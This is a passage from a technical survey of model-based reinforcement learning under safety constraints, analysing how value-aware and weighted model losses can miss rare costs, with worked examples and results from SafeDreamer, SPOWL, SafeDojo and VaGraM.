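Σ [ (G_{t+k} − v(z_k))² + (r_{t+k} − r̂(z_k))² ], summed from k = 0 to K,

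where r_{t+k} is the real reward, r̂ the predicted one and v the predicted value. The target G_{t+k} combines n real rewards with a value estimate for the state n steps later:

G_{t+k} = r_{t+k} + γ r_{t+k+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r_{t+k+n−1} + γⁿ v(state at t+k+n).

The real program sorts rewards and values into bins and uses cross-entropy instead of squared error. It also learns to predict the policy. No term in the loss compares a predicted latent with the encoding of what the agent saw, so z₁ to z_K can contain anything as long as the predicted rewards and values are right.

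Grimm and colleagues proved that the squared error in proper value equivalence, for the policy that collected the data, is at most a constant times the average of this loss over states. So if the loss is very small, the model's values for that policy are nearly correct. The proof assumes that the largest error in the value estimate is at most a fixed multiple of the average error. The constant depends on that multiple, which could be huge in an environment with rare, dangerous states.

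The bound also covers only one policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires all deterministic policies. To cover more of them, the team stored MuZero's earlier policies with their value estimates and trained the model on those as well. This produced a small but significant improvement in the median score on 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of experience. The result doesn't show how MuZero's model behaves on policies unlike any it has trained on.

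### Random models can learn the wrong values

The bound has another gap in random environments, where the targets vary from run to run and so the loss never reaches zero. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that the model that minimises the loss can have the wrong values, even when the data cover every state and action and the model class contains the true model. They call such a loss uncalibrated. Their result applies to MuZero's loss and to the iterative value-aware loss whenever the model itself is random and training estimates its average from samples.

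The reason is a variance term. Let x̂ be a next state sampled from the model and s′ the real one. The expected squared difference in their values is

E[(V(x̂) − V(s′))²] = (E[V(x̂)] − E[V(s′)])² + Var V(x̂) + Var V(s′).

Training should minimise the first term on the right. The last term doesn't depend on the model, but the model can reduce the middle term by becoming less random than the environment.

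For example, suppose the next state is worth 10 with a probability of 30% and otherwise 0, so that its expected value is 3. If the model gives the good state a probability q, the formula becomes 30 + 40q. It is lowest at q = 0, where the predicted value is 0 instead of 3. Averaging several model samples before squaring reduces the variance term but doesn't remove it:

| Model samples per transition | Best q under the loss | Predicted value |
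|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Exact average | 0.30 | 3.0 |

If the 10 were a penalty of −10, a model trained on single samples would learn to ignore a 30% chance of harm.

The error comes from randomness in the model, not in the environment. A deterministic model has no variance, so the loss is calibrated for it whether or not the environment is random. However, the model needs a single next state worth 3, and a world with only two outcomes has no such state. Voelcker and colleagues proved that a suitable deterministic model exists for one-step predictions if the states form a connected, bounded space and the values and transition probabilities vary continuously. In such a space, there is a latent state worth 3 somewhere between one worth 0 and one worth 10. Training may still not find a suitable model.

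MuZero's loss also trains the value function, which causes a second problem even if the stochastic model is perfect. In the example, the model may sample the good state when the real environment produced the bad one, and the loss then pulls the good state's value toward the bad state's target. If the agent can reach the two states only from this starting point, both end up with a value of 3. That is the correct average, but the planner can no longer distinguish the two states.

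### The correction and its results

The unwanted variance comes from the model, which can be sampled as many times as needed. Voelcker and colleagues therefore estimate the variance from at least two samples and subtract it from the loss. This corrects the model's training but not the values of individual states, so they train the value function separately, with a standard loss that compares each real state's value with the reward and value that follow it.

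For k samples with values V₁ to V_k and mean V̄, the correction should subtract Σ(Vᵢ − V̄)² / (k(k − 1)). The formula in the paper divides by k alone. This gives the same result for two samples but subtracts too much when there are more. Taken literally with four samples, the formula would move the predicted value in the example from 2.3 to 3.7, past the true value of 3.

Voelcker and colleagues first tested the losses on 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, using a fixed policy, the true rewards and models of limited rank. Models trained with the corrected iterative loss had the lowest value error except in nearly deterministic environments, where the correction didn't help. They also beat a model fitted by KL divergence. MuZero's loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models started out very random.

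They then trained neural networks on seven simulated tasks, three with a humanoid and four with a dog. Correcting MuZero's loss clearly improved performance on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. Correcting the iterative loss had a small effect. Stochastic models outperformed deterministic ones on the dog tasks, but a deterministic model trained with the iterative loss did best on the humanoid tasks. The simulator is deterministic, so these tasks don't show how much the correction helps in a large stochastic environment.

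*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sought to explain why value-aware losses had brought little improvement with deep networks, and proposed weighting state errors by the slope of the value function instead. Voelcker and colleagues later found that the iterative loss was stable with a modern latent architecture, but on the humanoid tasks it achieved almost nothing without an auxiliary loss that trains the model to predict the next latent.

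That auxiliary loss brings back part of the original mismatch. With squared error, it pushes a deterministic model toward the average next latent, whose value generally differs from the average value of the possible next latents. In the braking example, the average stopping distance is 20.4 m, which is short of the obstacle, so its value is 0. The true expected value of holding speed is 0.02 × (−100) = −2. The two agree for every distribution of outcomes only if the value function is linear in the latent, which it can't be if it drops sharply at the point of collision.

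## Does a model that preserves reward value also preserve constraint cost?

In general it does not. Suppose an action can lead to three states, each with its own reward value and cost value.

| Next state | Reward value | Cost value | True probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected reward value is 10 under both sets of probabilities, so a loss that compares reward values is zero. The expected cost value is 0.1 in reality and 0 in the model. With a budget of 0.05, the planner accepts an action whose true expected cost is twice that. For example, state 2 might be on a route that cuts across the corner of a forbidden zone and reaches the goal just as quickly.

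Likelihood training would have ruled this model out, because the model gives zero probability to an event that happens 10% of the time. Value-aware training allows it because states 1 and 2 have the same reward value. The error can also build up over a run. If a robot has a 10% chance of incurring a cost of 1 at every step and its model predicts none, the true expected discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is 10 and the predicted cost is 0.

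### When matching other functions is enough

The cost value function obeys its own Bellman equation, as *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. *Markov Decision Processes with Long-Term Average Constraints* (2021) accordingly defines one Bellman error for the reward and a separate one for each cost. If the rewards and costs themselves are known, the two errors for a given state and action are

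γ Σ Δ(s′) V_R(s′) and γ Σ Δ(s′) V_C(s′), where Δ(s′) = p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a).

Both sums contain the same probability errors Δ but weight them differently. The first can therefore be zero when the second is not.

Now suppose the model gives the correct expected next value for the functions v₁ to v_k, so that Σ Δ vᵢ = 0 for each of them. If the cost value function is a weighted sum of these functions plus a constant,

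V_C = α₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_k v_k,

then Σ Δ V_C = 0 as well. The constant makes no difference because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The model therefore preserves expected cost if V_C lies in the span of the functions it matches, with constants included. Grimm and colleagues proved the underlying result for ordinary MDPs, and the argument is the same when one of the functions is a cost.

If V_C lies outside that span, some set of errors Δ leaves the expected value of every vᵢ correct but changes the expected cost. When every next state has a positive true probability, a small enough error of this kind still gives valid probabilities, so a model can pass every test on v₁ to v_k and still get the cost wrong. In the three-state example, every weighted sum of the reward value and a constant is the same in states 1 and 2, but the cost value differs between them, so it lies outside the span.

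The condition also has an approximate version. If the closest function in the span differs from V_C by at most e in any state, the error in expected cost is at most e × Σ |Δ|. In the example, the closest function is 0.5 in states 1 and 2 and 0 in state 3, so e = 0.5. The absolute probability errors sum to 0.2, so the bound is 0.1, which equals the true error.

In a few problems, a model that preserves reward value automatically preserves constraint cost. For example, if a delivery robot earns 1 per parcel and uses 0.2 litres of a limited fuel budget on each, then the cost value V_C is 0.2 times the reward value V_R. Safety costs seldom follow reward so closely. The general solution is to add V_C to the functions that the model must match. In an environment with many states, matching one more function restricts the model only slightly. But each policy has its own cost value function, so a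 planner that compares many policies needs a model that matches many of these functions.

### Features that matter only for safety

Grimm and colleagues count it as an advantage of proper value equivalence that a model may give any dynamics at all to features that don't affect reward value. A feature that marks a hazard can be one of these. In the corridor example, a lamp switches on or off at random at every step, and a model in which it never changes still finds the best policy. Suppose the lamp now shows that a machine is running, and each step in cell 3 with the lamp on costs 1. For a robot that stays in cell 3, with γ = 0.9, the costs are:

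| Lamp at the start | True cost value | Cost value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 4.5 | 0 |
| On | 5.5 | 10 |

The model's reward values are still correct. With a budget of 1, the model would permit staying in cell 3 whenever the run began with the lamp off.

If a model gives every policy both its true expected return and its true expected cost, the model and the real environment have the same permitted policies and the same best one among them, because the constrained problem depends on a policy only through these two values.

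But "every policy" has to include policies that choose at random. Deterministic policies are enough for reward alone, but may not be under a cost budget. Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, another has zero reward and zero cost, and the budget is half the cost of always taking the first. The best stationary policy takes each action half the time, whereas the only deterministic one within budget earns nothing. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions in which a model has the right values for all deterministic policies and the wrong value for a random one. This error is harmless in their setting, but it could matter under a constraint.

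### Matching reward and cost at a single price

Lagrangian methods combine the two signals into one reward, R − λC, so a developer might train the model to preserve the combined value V_R − λV_C. That requires only

Σ Δ V_R = λ Σ Δ V_C,

which lets an error in reward cancel an error in cost. Take the three states again with λ = 5, which gives them combined values of 10, 5 and 0. A model with probabilities of 0.95, 0 and 0.05 matches the true expected value of 9.5:

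| | Expected reward value | Expected cost value | Combined, λ = 1 | Combined, λ = 5 | Combined, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Model | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The model underestimates the reward by 0.5 and the cost by 0.1, and at λ = 5 the two errors cancel. If the algorithm adjusts λ using predicted cost, it will lower λ, because the predicted cost of 0 is below the budget of 0.05. If it uses the cost of real episodes instead, it will raise λ, but the action's value in the model will stay at 9.5 because λ is multiplied by a predicted cost of 0.

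For a fixed policy, matching the combined value at two different multipliers, λ₁ and λ₂, is enough to rule out errors in both cost and reward. Subtracting one condition from the other gives (λ₁ − λ₂) Σ Δ V_C = 0, so the cost error must be zero, and then so must the reward error. In practice the match is only approximate. If the combined value is accurate to within ε at both multipliers, the cost error can be as large as 2ε / |λ₁ − λ₂|. With multipliers of 5 and 5.1 and an ε of 0.01, that is 0.2, four times the budget. Two close multipliers therefore add little protection, and the multiplier often settles as training goes on.

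The policy usually also changes with λ. Matching one policy at λ₁ and another at λ₂ gives only two conditions, which cannot determine four errors, one in each policy's reward value function and one in each policy's cost value function. Matching reward and cost separately for each policy avoids both problems.

### Correct averages can hide different risks

Even a model with the correct expected cost for every policy can fail if the constraint limits the cost of the worst runs. The earlier policy costs 100 in 1 run of every 100 and nothing in the others. A model in which every run costs 1 has the right expected cost, but it puts the average cost of the worst 1% of runs at 1, when the true figure is 100.

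Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same problem for rewards. Their example has one state and two actions. Action a always gives a reward of 0, and action b gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. With γ = ½, the return from always choosing b is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. In the model, both actions always give a reward of 0. Every policy has a value of 0 in both the environment and the model, so the model is properly value equivalent.

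An agent concerned with the worst 5% of runs should choose a, because those runs return −1.9 on average under b. The model gives the agent no reason to prefer either action. It also assigns zero probability to a return below −1, whereas the true probability under b is 25%.

Kastner and colleagues proved that if planning with a properly value equivalent model always leads to the best policy for some risk measure, that measure must be an increasing function of expected return. If a measure ranks two lotteries with the same mean differently, a model can replace both with their mean without changing any value function, and a planner that uses the model may pick the worse lottery.

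They also put a lower bound on the possible loss for spectral risk measures, which average the outcomes using weights that never increase from the worst outcome to the best. Expected return gives every outcome a weight of 1. CVaR at 5% gives the worst 5% a weight of 20 and the rest a weight of 0. Suppose a measure gives the best ε share of outcomes a weight of at most δ. According to the published bound, there is an environment and a properly value equivalent model for which planning loses at least

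R_max / (1 − γ) × ε(1 − δ(1 − ε)).

This formula can't be right for every δ, because at δ = 1 it gives a loss for expected return, even though such models are sufficient for that objective. Redoing the calculation with weights that average 1 changes the last factor to ε(1 − δ), which makes the loss for expected return zero. The two versions agree when δ = 0, as it does for CVaR. For the worst 5% of runs, ε is 0.95 and the loss in the example is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, nearly half the range of returns. The proof uses a version of the one-state example with γ = ½, so it doesn't establish the bound for longer horizons.

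### Matching more than the mean

The first remedy Kastner and colleagues propose is a model that reproduces each policy's whole distribution of returns. Planning with such a model is optimal for any risk measure, but they consider the model intractable to learn because a distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom.

Their practical version matches a chosen list of statistics, such as the mean and the mean square. They prove that it supports any risk measure equal to a weighted sum of those statistics plus a constant, which is another span condition. Any other function of the matched statistics also works, because the model predicts them correctly for every policy. The mean and the mean square therefore determine the variance, but not CVaR.

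The experiments nevertheless used CVaR, in this case the average of the worst half of runs. In three small environments, the team fitted models by likelihood, by proper value equivalence and by matching the first two moments, using 1,000 random policies and 20 seeds. They then planned for that average. The moment-matching models led to better policies than the value-equivalent ones in all three environments. This is encouraging, but the worst half of runs is a mild test for a method meant to guard against rare harm.

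A larger experiment added learned models to an existing algorithm for trading options, with only 10,000 interactions and ten seeds. The statistic-matching model improved on the original algorithm at every CVaR level below about 80%, while the value-equivalent model did poorly at the more cautious levels. The statistic-matching model's advantage over a likelihood model grew as the number of irrelevant state variables rose from two to six.

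For large problems, the training loss is the squared difference between the statistics at the real next state and those at a next state sampled from the model. Voelcker and colleagues showed that losses of this form are uncalibrated, so a model that samples its next states would tend to learn too little randomness. This is especially harmful when the model is meant to represent risk. The experiments also had only one reward signal. To protect a separate limit on bad runs, the model would have to match the relevant statistics of the cost as well.

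### What a cost predictor adds

Most safe agents take a simpler approach and add a cost predictor, a small network that reads the model's latent state and outputs the immediate cost. If the cost loss also trains the encoder, it helps keep information about hazards in the latent state, but it does not ensure that the model predicts the right transitions. In the three-state example, the model would predict a cost of 0 even with a perfect cost predictor, because it never predicts state 2.

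*SafeDreamer* (2023) builds on DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy on runs simulated in a latent world model. SafeDreamer's world-model loss has five terms. Two KL terms, weighted 0.1 and 0.5, pull the predicted and encoded latents together. The other three are the negative log-likelihoods of the observation, the reward and the cost, each weighted 1. *FOSP* (2024), which fine-tunes policies first learned from stored data, uses the same loss.

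The cost term scores predictions made from states that include an encoding of the real observation. It therefore trains the predictor to recognise a hazard that is already in view, while the model learns to predict when a hazard will appear mostly from the KL terms. SafeDreamer also learns a cost value function, but from imagined runs. If a hazard never appears in those runs, the cost values will leave it out too.

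SPOWL, a 2025 algorithm by Latyshev and colleagues, comes closer to meeting the span condition. It extends TD-MPC2, an agent that plans in latent space and never reconstructs observations. Its loss contains the squared error of the next latent and cross-entropy terms for reward, reward value, cost and cost value. The cost-value term trains the latent to carry information about future harm as well as immediate harm. But the squared-error term still pulls the predicted latent toward the average of the encoded next states, and the cost value of that average may differ from the expected cost value of the next state.

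In *SafeDojo* (2026), the cost labels don't shape the latent. The video model, which has 14 billion parameters, is trained separately from the safety predictor, which has 1 million. The predictor is trained with binary cross-entropy. It reads the current latent and the next eight proposed robot actions, and outputs the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. For those eight steps, it doesn't depend on the frames that the video model predicts. After that, it relies on latents that the video model generated.

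### Too few examples of harm

*SafeDreamer* reports that sparse costs make the cost value function hard to learn. It predicts a distribution over bins on a logarithmic scale, which helps with values of very different sizes but doesn't supply more examples of harm.

It also uses a cost threshold of 2 instead of 0 for tasks with camera images. The predictors output small positive costs even in safe states, so a planner with a threshold of 0 might reject every plan. When it plans online, the system scales the predicted cost of a 15-step plan up to a whole episode. For an episode of 1,000 steps, ignoring discounting, a plan passes only if its total predicted cost is below 0.03, so an error of 0.002 per step is enough to change the decision.

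Latyshev and colleagues found that the imbalance between safe and unsafe transitions slowed the learning of costs and made early predictions too optimistic. Summing predicted costs over their three-step horizon also gave too little warning. With a limit of 1 per plan, a 200-step episode could accumulate about 70 violations. When they included the cost value function, the agent barely explored at first, because the untrained policy was unsafe and every plan therefore had a high estimated cost.

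SPOWL's solution is a relative threshold. A plan must have at least the average predicted reward of the current policy's own simulated runs, and at most their average predicted cost. This comparison is unaffected if the model underestimates all costs by the same proportion. However, the planning step has no fixed cost budget. Only the policy's training applies one, by penalising predicted cost values above 0.1. SPOWL averages the estimates of five cost-value networks, because taking the lowest led to dangerous violations and taking the highest was too pessimistic.

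*SafeDojo* deliberately collects the missing examples. For each group of four tasks, its training set has 750 simulated runs with a collision and 750 without. The real-robot demonstrations are all collision-free. The simulated runs give the safety predictor far more examples of contact than normal operation would, but because contact is overrepresented, the predicted probabilities may not match the true frequencies in use.

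### How much reward and cost did these agents achieve?

In Car-Racing, where each step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the cost, *SafeDreamer* earned 98% of DreamerV3's reward with an average cost of 0.04 per episode, compared with 580 for DreamerV3. Two agents can therefore earn almost the same reward at very different costs. On FormulaOne, a harder driving task, *SafeDreamer* earned 21% less reward than DreamerV3 and reduced the cost from 56 to 0.43. DreamerV3 isn't designed to limit cost, so these comparisons test the whole safety system, not just the cost predictor.

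Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, which also ignores cost. The table shows results for four of their seven tasks after 5 million training steps. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Point robot, more obstacles | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 |
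| Point robot, push a box | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 |
| Car robot, reach goals | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 |

SPOWL kept most of the reward on three of the tasks and half of it on the one with more obstacles. SafeDreamer's results are weaker here than in its own paper, which mainly used camera images. Latyshev and colleagues gave every algorithm numerical sensor readings instead.

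The two papers also disagree about whether it helps to reconstruct observations. *SafeDreamer* reports that the reconstruction loss greatly affects how far the agent can reduce cost. Adding a decoder to SPOWL lowered the reward without improving safety. One possible reason is that SPOWL already learns from cost values and numerical readings, so its latent depends less on reconstruction for information about hazards.

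*SafeDojo*'s main measure is safe success, which means completing the task without touching an obstacle. The last two columns average the published results for 16 simulated tasks.

| Method | Task success | Safe success | Collision-free episodes | Contact steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, a geometric action filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% | 10.8 |
| SafeVLA, constrained but without a world model | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 16.1 |
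| WMPO, a world model without a safety cost | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% | 15.4 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% | 10.6 |

SafeDojo had clearly more collision-free episodes than WMPO, which suggests that the safety signal helps. Its lead over SafeVLA in safe success came mainly from completing more tasks, since their shares of collision-free episodes differed by only 1.5 points, although SafeDojo did reduce the time spent in contact by a third. Its lead in safe success almost disappeared when the obstacles were in places not used in training.

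The difference was larger on real robots, with 50 trials per method. SafeDojo completed 38 trials and touched an obstacle in 3 of those. WoVR, a world-model method without a safety cost, completed 33 and touched an obstacle in 22.

The evidence for the safety predictor's own contribution is weaker. On one simulated task, removing it lowered safe success from 48% to 38%. The published rates for single tasks differ by multiples of 2 points, which suggests 50 episodes per task. If so, a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. Judging reward and safety from the predicted future frames alone gave 36% safe success, and adding those frames to the usual inputs gave 50%.

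On held-out data, the predictor scored between 91% and 97% on ROC-AUC, the probability that it rates a random step with contact above a random step without. This is good evidence that it ranks risks well. But halving all its predicted probabilities would leave the score unchanged, and a budget depends on their actual values.

The budget in SafeDojo limits the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities in a run to 0.2, so it does not limit expected cost either. On the task used for these tests, the predicted value averaged 0.101, well within the limit, but 28% of evaluation episodes included a collision. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the limit in the model does not show that the policy meets the original cost constraint in deployment.

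## Can the training loss be weighted toward the errors that matter?

Yes, and it is one of the least disruptive remedies, since the model, the planner and most of the training code stay the same. With squared error, the weighted loss is

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (fⱼ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − s′ᵢⱼ)²,

where i runs over the logged transitions and j over the numbers that describe the state. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary least squares. A designer can weight whole transitions, for example by counting a skid more heavily than an uneventful second of driving. The alternative is to weight state dimensions, so that an error in the car's position counts more than one in the outside temperature. Control engineers had already weighted errors by frequency.

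Weighting the loss makes a difference only when the model can't predict every logged next state exactly, because exact predictions give zero loss whatever the weights are. If the environment is random, a flexible model trained on squared error predicts the average next state for each state and action, and weights that depend only on the state and action leave this average unchanged. Weights that depend on the outcome shift it toward the outcomes with larger weights. That can protect against a rare harm, but it also makes the model overstate how often the harm occurs.

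### Weights for whole transitions

In their 2020 study, Lambert and colleagues weighted each transition by c·exp(−d), where c is a constant and d is the distance to the nearest of 200 points on an expert's run. They sampled 25 million cartpole transitions evenly across the state-action space, then trained models on between 10 and 2,500 of them. The weighting raised reward when the training set was small, but results became more variable with larger sets. Reward also fell when all the training data lay very close to the expert's path, because the planner's random search strayed from that path and the model was not robust to this.

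The method needs the optimal trajectory in advance, which makes it impractical, as Lambert and colleagues acknowledge. They considered weighting by reward instead, because it is always available. But in many tasks the reward depends on the distance to a target, so the model would learn the area around the target well and the route to it poorly.

D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, had already derived weights that need no expert. Their algorithm improves a policy in small steps using a fixed set of logged runs, and the weights come from a bound on how far model error can distort the direction of each step. The transition at time t gets the weight

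γᵗ × ρₜ × Gₜ.

Here ρₜ is the probability of the actions recorded so far under the current policy, divided by their probability under the logging policy. Gₜ adds up, over the same steps, how sensitive the current policy's action probabilities are to its parameters, so steps where changing the parameters would not change those probabilities add nothing.

They tested the idea on a 5 × 5 grid where each move has opposite effects in the upper and lower areas. Their model predicted a move's effect from the action alone, so it could not be right in both areas. The policy was already settled in the lower area, so the weights made the model prioritize accuracy in the upper one. The resulting policies beat those from a maximum-likelihood model at every dataset size tested. The method also did better in a minigolf game and with a simulated swimming robot.

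The factor ρₜ is a product over time steps, so it can become extreme. After 100 steps, it is about 130 if the current policy makes each logged action 5% more likely than before, and about 0.006 if it makes each one 5% less likely. A few runs then dominate the fit, and D'Oro and colleagues suggest stopping when the effective number of samples gets too low.

Later methods also give more weight to transitions that resemble the current policy's behaviour. Wei and colleagues report that one of them, transition occupancy matching, clearly outperformed, in all but one test environment, a method that weights errors by the slope of the value function.

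All these weights have a drawback for safety, because a good policy stays away from hazards and so transitions near a hazard count for little. Under the expert-distance weighting, a transition at distance 5 has less than 1% of the weight of one on the expert's path. Weighting by success can be worse. Wei and colleagues describe a method that weights each logged run by its total return, which makes the model optimistic, and the method has to correct for this when it trains the policy.

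### The price of a heavy weight

Suppose a designer does the opposite and gives more weight to dangerous outcomes. In the braking example without a wet-road sensor, the model must predict one stopping distance for all roads. If each wet run has weight k, the best constant is

(0.98 × 20 + 0.02k × 40) / (0.98 + 0.02k).

| Weight on wet runs | Predicted distance | Unweighted mean squared error | On wet roads | On dry roads |
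|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 m | 7.8 | Collision | Normal driving |
| 10 | 23.4 m | 16.8 | Collision | Normal driving |
| 48 | 29.9 m | 98.0 | Collision | Normal driving |
| 49 | 30.0 m | 100.0 | Safe | Slows too early |

Raising the weight on wet-road errors from 1 to 48 makes the predictions much worse and prevents no collisions. At 49 the car becomes safe, but it also slows unnecessarily on the 98% of roads that are dry. No weight gives good behaviour on both wet and dry roads, because the model cannot distinguish them. If one road in 10,000 were wet, the weight would have to be 9,999 to make the car safe.

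Weighting the loss also distorts the output of a model that predicts probabilities. With a weight of 49 on wet-road examples, the model would put the chance of a wet road at 50% instead of 2%. With the same weight on a danger whose true probability is 0.05%, it would predict 2.4%, so a planner with a 1% limit would reject a plan whose true risk is well within that limit.

Heavy weights also make the result depend on very few samples. For 98 dry runs with weight 1 and 2 wet runs with weight 49, the effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw², is about 8, so the weighted average is roughly as noisy as one based on 8 equally weighted runs. The number of wet runs also varies by chance. If a log of 100 runs contains only one, the weighted prediction is 26.6 m and the car is unsafe again. The chance of logging fewer than two wet runs is 40%. With a weight of 99, one wet run would be enough,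 but no weight helps if the log contains none.

### Weighting by the slope of the value function

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed weights that come from the agent's own value estimates. Their method, VaGraM, starts from the iterative value-aware loss, which for a deterministic model is

(V(f) − V(s′))²,

where f is the predicted next state and s′ the real one. If the prediction is close to s′, a first-order expansion gives

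V(f) ≈ V(s′) + Σⱼ gⱼ (fⱼ − s′ⱼ),

where gⱼ is the slope of V at s′ in dimension j. Substituting this into the loss cancels V(s′) and leaves

(Σⱼ gⱼ (fⱼ − s′ⱼ))².

This step solves one of two problems that Voelcker and colleagues found in the original loss. The original loss evaluates V at the predicted state, which may be a state the agent has never visited, where the value estimate is meaningless. The model can still achieve a low loss there if the estimate happens to equal V(s′). In a test with a pendulum and a small neural network, the model converged to predictions outside the states the pendulum can reach, and the loss diverged when the value function was updated. The expanded loss needs only the slope of V at real next states, where the value function has training data.

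The remaining problem is that errors in different dimensions can cancel. Suppose the slopes are 3 and 1. Errors of −1 and 3 give 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, and so do errors of −100 and 300, although the expansion isn't valid that far from s′. To prevent this, Voelcker and colleagues replaced the squared sum with a sum of squares, which bounds it from above apart from a constant factor:

Σⱼ gⱼ² (fⱼ − s′ⱼ)².

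The two pairs of errors now have losses of 18 and 180,000. This loss is squared error with the weight wᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ². Its only best prediction is the real next state, unless some slope is exactly zero. Because the slopes vary from state to state, the formula weights both dimensions and transitions. But the loss also penalises errors that would have cancelled, so it no longer measures value error exactly.

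The expansion also assumes little randomness in the environment. A 20 m error in stopping distance is much too large for a first-order approximation.

### Do large networks make weighting unnecessary?

Voelcker and colleagues tested their loss, VaGraM, in MBPO, an algorithm that trains a policy on short simulated runs. The task was to control Hopper, a one-legged robot. With the standard networks of four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, VaGraM and maximum likelihood performed equally well. With two layers of 64 neurons, policies trained using the maximum-likelihood models could not keep the robot upright even briefly, while those trained using VaGraM performed nearly as well as before.

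Another cause of that advantage was that VaGraM predicted a single state, while the likelihood models predicted a mean and a variance. When retrained on plain squared error, the small comparison models earned much more reward, though still less than VaGraM and with some instability.

The team also added numbers to the robot's observations that changed in complicated ways but didn't affect the task. Five of these distractors harmed neither VaGraM nor maximum likelihood. With 15, VaGraM earned significantly more reward than maximum likelihood, and a model trained on plain squared error did no better than the likelihood model. With 20, neither VaGraM nor maximum likelihood could balance the robot consistently. Voelcker and colleagues explain that the value function had too little data to distinguish relevant dimensions from irrelevant ones, so its slopes were poor weights for the model's errors.

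These results partly support the argument that objective mismatch will disappear as models grow. A network that can fit everything doesn't have to trade accuracy on one prediction for accuracy on another, and the standard network was large enough for Hopper and two other simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On a fourth robot, Ant, VaGraM was unstable, apparently because the value function's slopes varied too sharply between states. Normalising the value function fixed the instability on Ant but badly hurt performance on HalfCheetah.

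The distractors show that whether a network is large enough depends on what it has to predict. A camera image contains far more irrelevant detail than 15 extra numbers do. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) addresses such detail in DreamerV3. It weights each pixel's reconstruction error by how strongly the pixel affects the policy's action, so training focuses on the parts of the image that the policy uses.

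More capacity also cannot make up for a missing sensor, as in the braking example, or for missing data. The gains Lambert and colleagues found with small datasets suggest that scarce data is a separate cause of mismatch. The swimming robot experiment by D'Oro and colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model they describe as powerful had only two layers of 32 neurons, smaller than the networks that failed on Hopper when trained by maximum likelihood.

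The Hopper comparisons measured reward alone, so they don't show whether large networks also get costs right.

### Using the slope of the cost value

The obvious extension to safety is to replace the reward value with the cost value V_C and use the weights

wᵢⱼ = (∂V_C/∂sⱼ)², evaluated at s′ᵢ.

To protect both signals, a designer can add the squared slopes of the reward value and the cost value. Using the slope of the combined value V_R − λV_C would again let reward and cost cancel. If a step toward a forbidden zone raises the reward value by 2 per metre and the cost value by 0.4 per metre, then at λ = 5 the combined slope is zero, and position errors would have no weight where the robot trades safety for speed.

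A more basic difficulty is that many costs are binary. Such a cost is 1 inside the forbidden zone and 0 outside, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the edge, where it is undefined. The cost value, which sums future costs, can have the same problem. If the environment and policy are deterministic, a small change in the starting state changes the sum only when it moves a later state across the edge, so the cost value is also flat almost everywhere.

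The braking example shows the effect of changing the cost. Here x is the stopping distance, and the model again has to predict a constant.

| Cost | Slope at 20 m (dry) | Slope at 40 m (wet) | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if x is at least 30 m, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Smooth step, 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 30)/5)) | 0.021 | 0.021 | 20.4 m |
| Signed distance to the limit, x − 30 | 1 | 1 | 20.4 m |
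| Overshoot, max(0, x − 30) | 0 | 1 | 40 m |

With the yes-or-no cost, every model has zero loss. Smoothing the step or using the distance to the limit makes the weights positive, but equal for wet and dry roads, so the best constant is still the unsafe 20.4 m that likelihood training gives. The slope measures how sensitive the cost is to an error, but doesn't compensate for the rarity of the dangerous state. Only the overshoot cost makes the car safe, and it does so by giving errors on dry roads zero weight. If the model had a wet-road sensor, this loss wouldn't constrain its dry-road predictions, so a designer would have to add some ordinary squared error.

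In practice the slopes would come from a learned cost-value function, such as the five networks that Latyshev and colleagues train. A neural network is smooth, so its slopes are rarely exactly zero, but near the edge of a hazard their size depends on how sharply the network has learned the step.

Stabilising the training could also remove the safety signal. Voelcker and colleagues had to cap the size of each slope vector at the 95th percentile because very large slopes disrupted training. With the overshoot cost, only the 2% of runs that are on wet roads have a slope above zero, so the 95th percentile is zero and the cap would remove the whole loss. The method was designed for reward, where most states have some slope, and cannot be used unchanged for rare costs.

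### Checking whether an error changes the decision

A driving study from the same year avoids slopes by asking whether a wrong prediction would make the car act differently. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, trained models to predict where pedestrians will walk over the next three seconds. For each pedestrian in a recorded scene, their method:

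1. computes the car's control output from everyone's recorded path;
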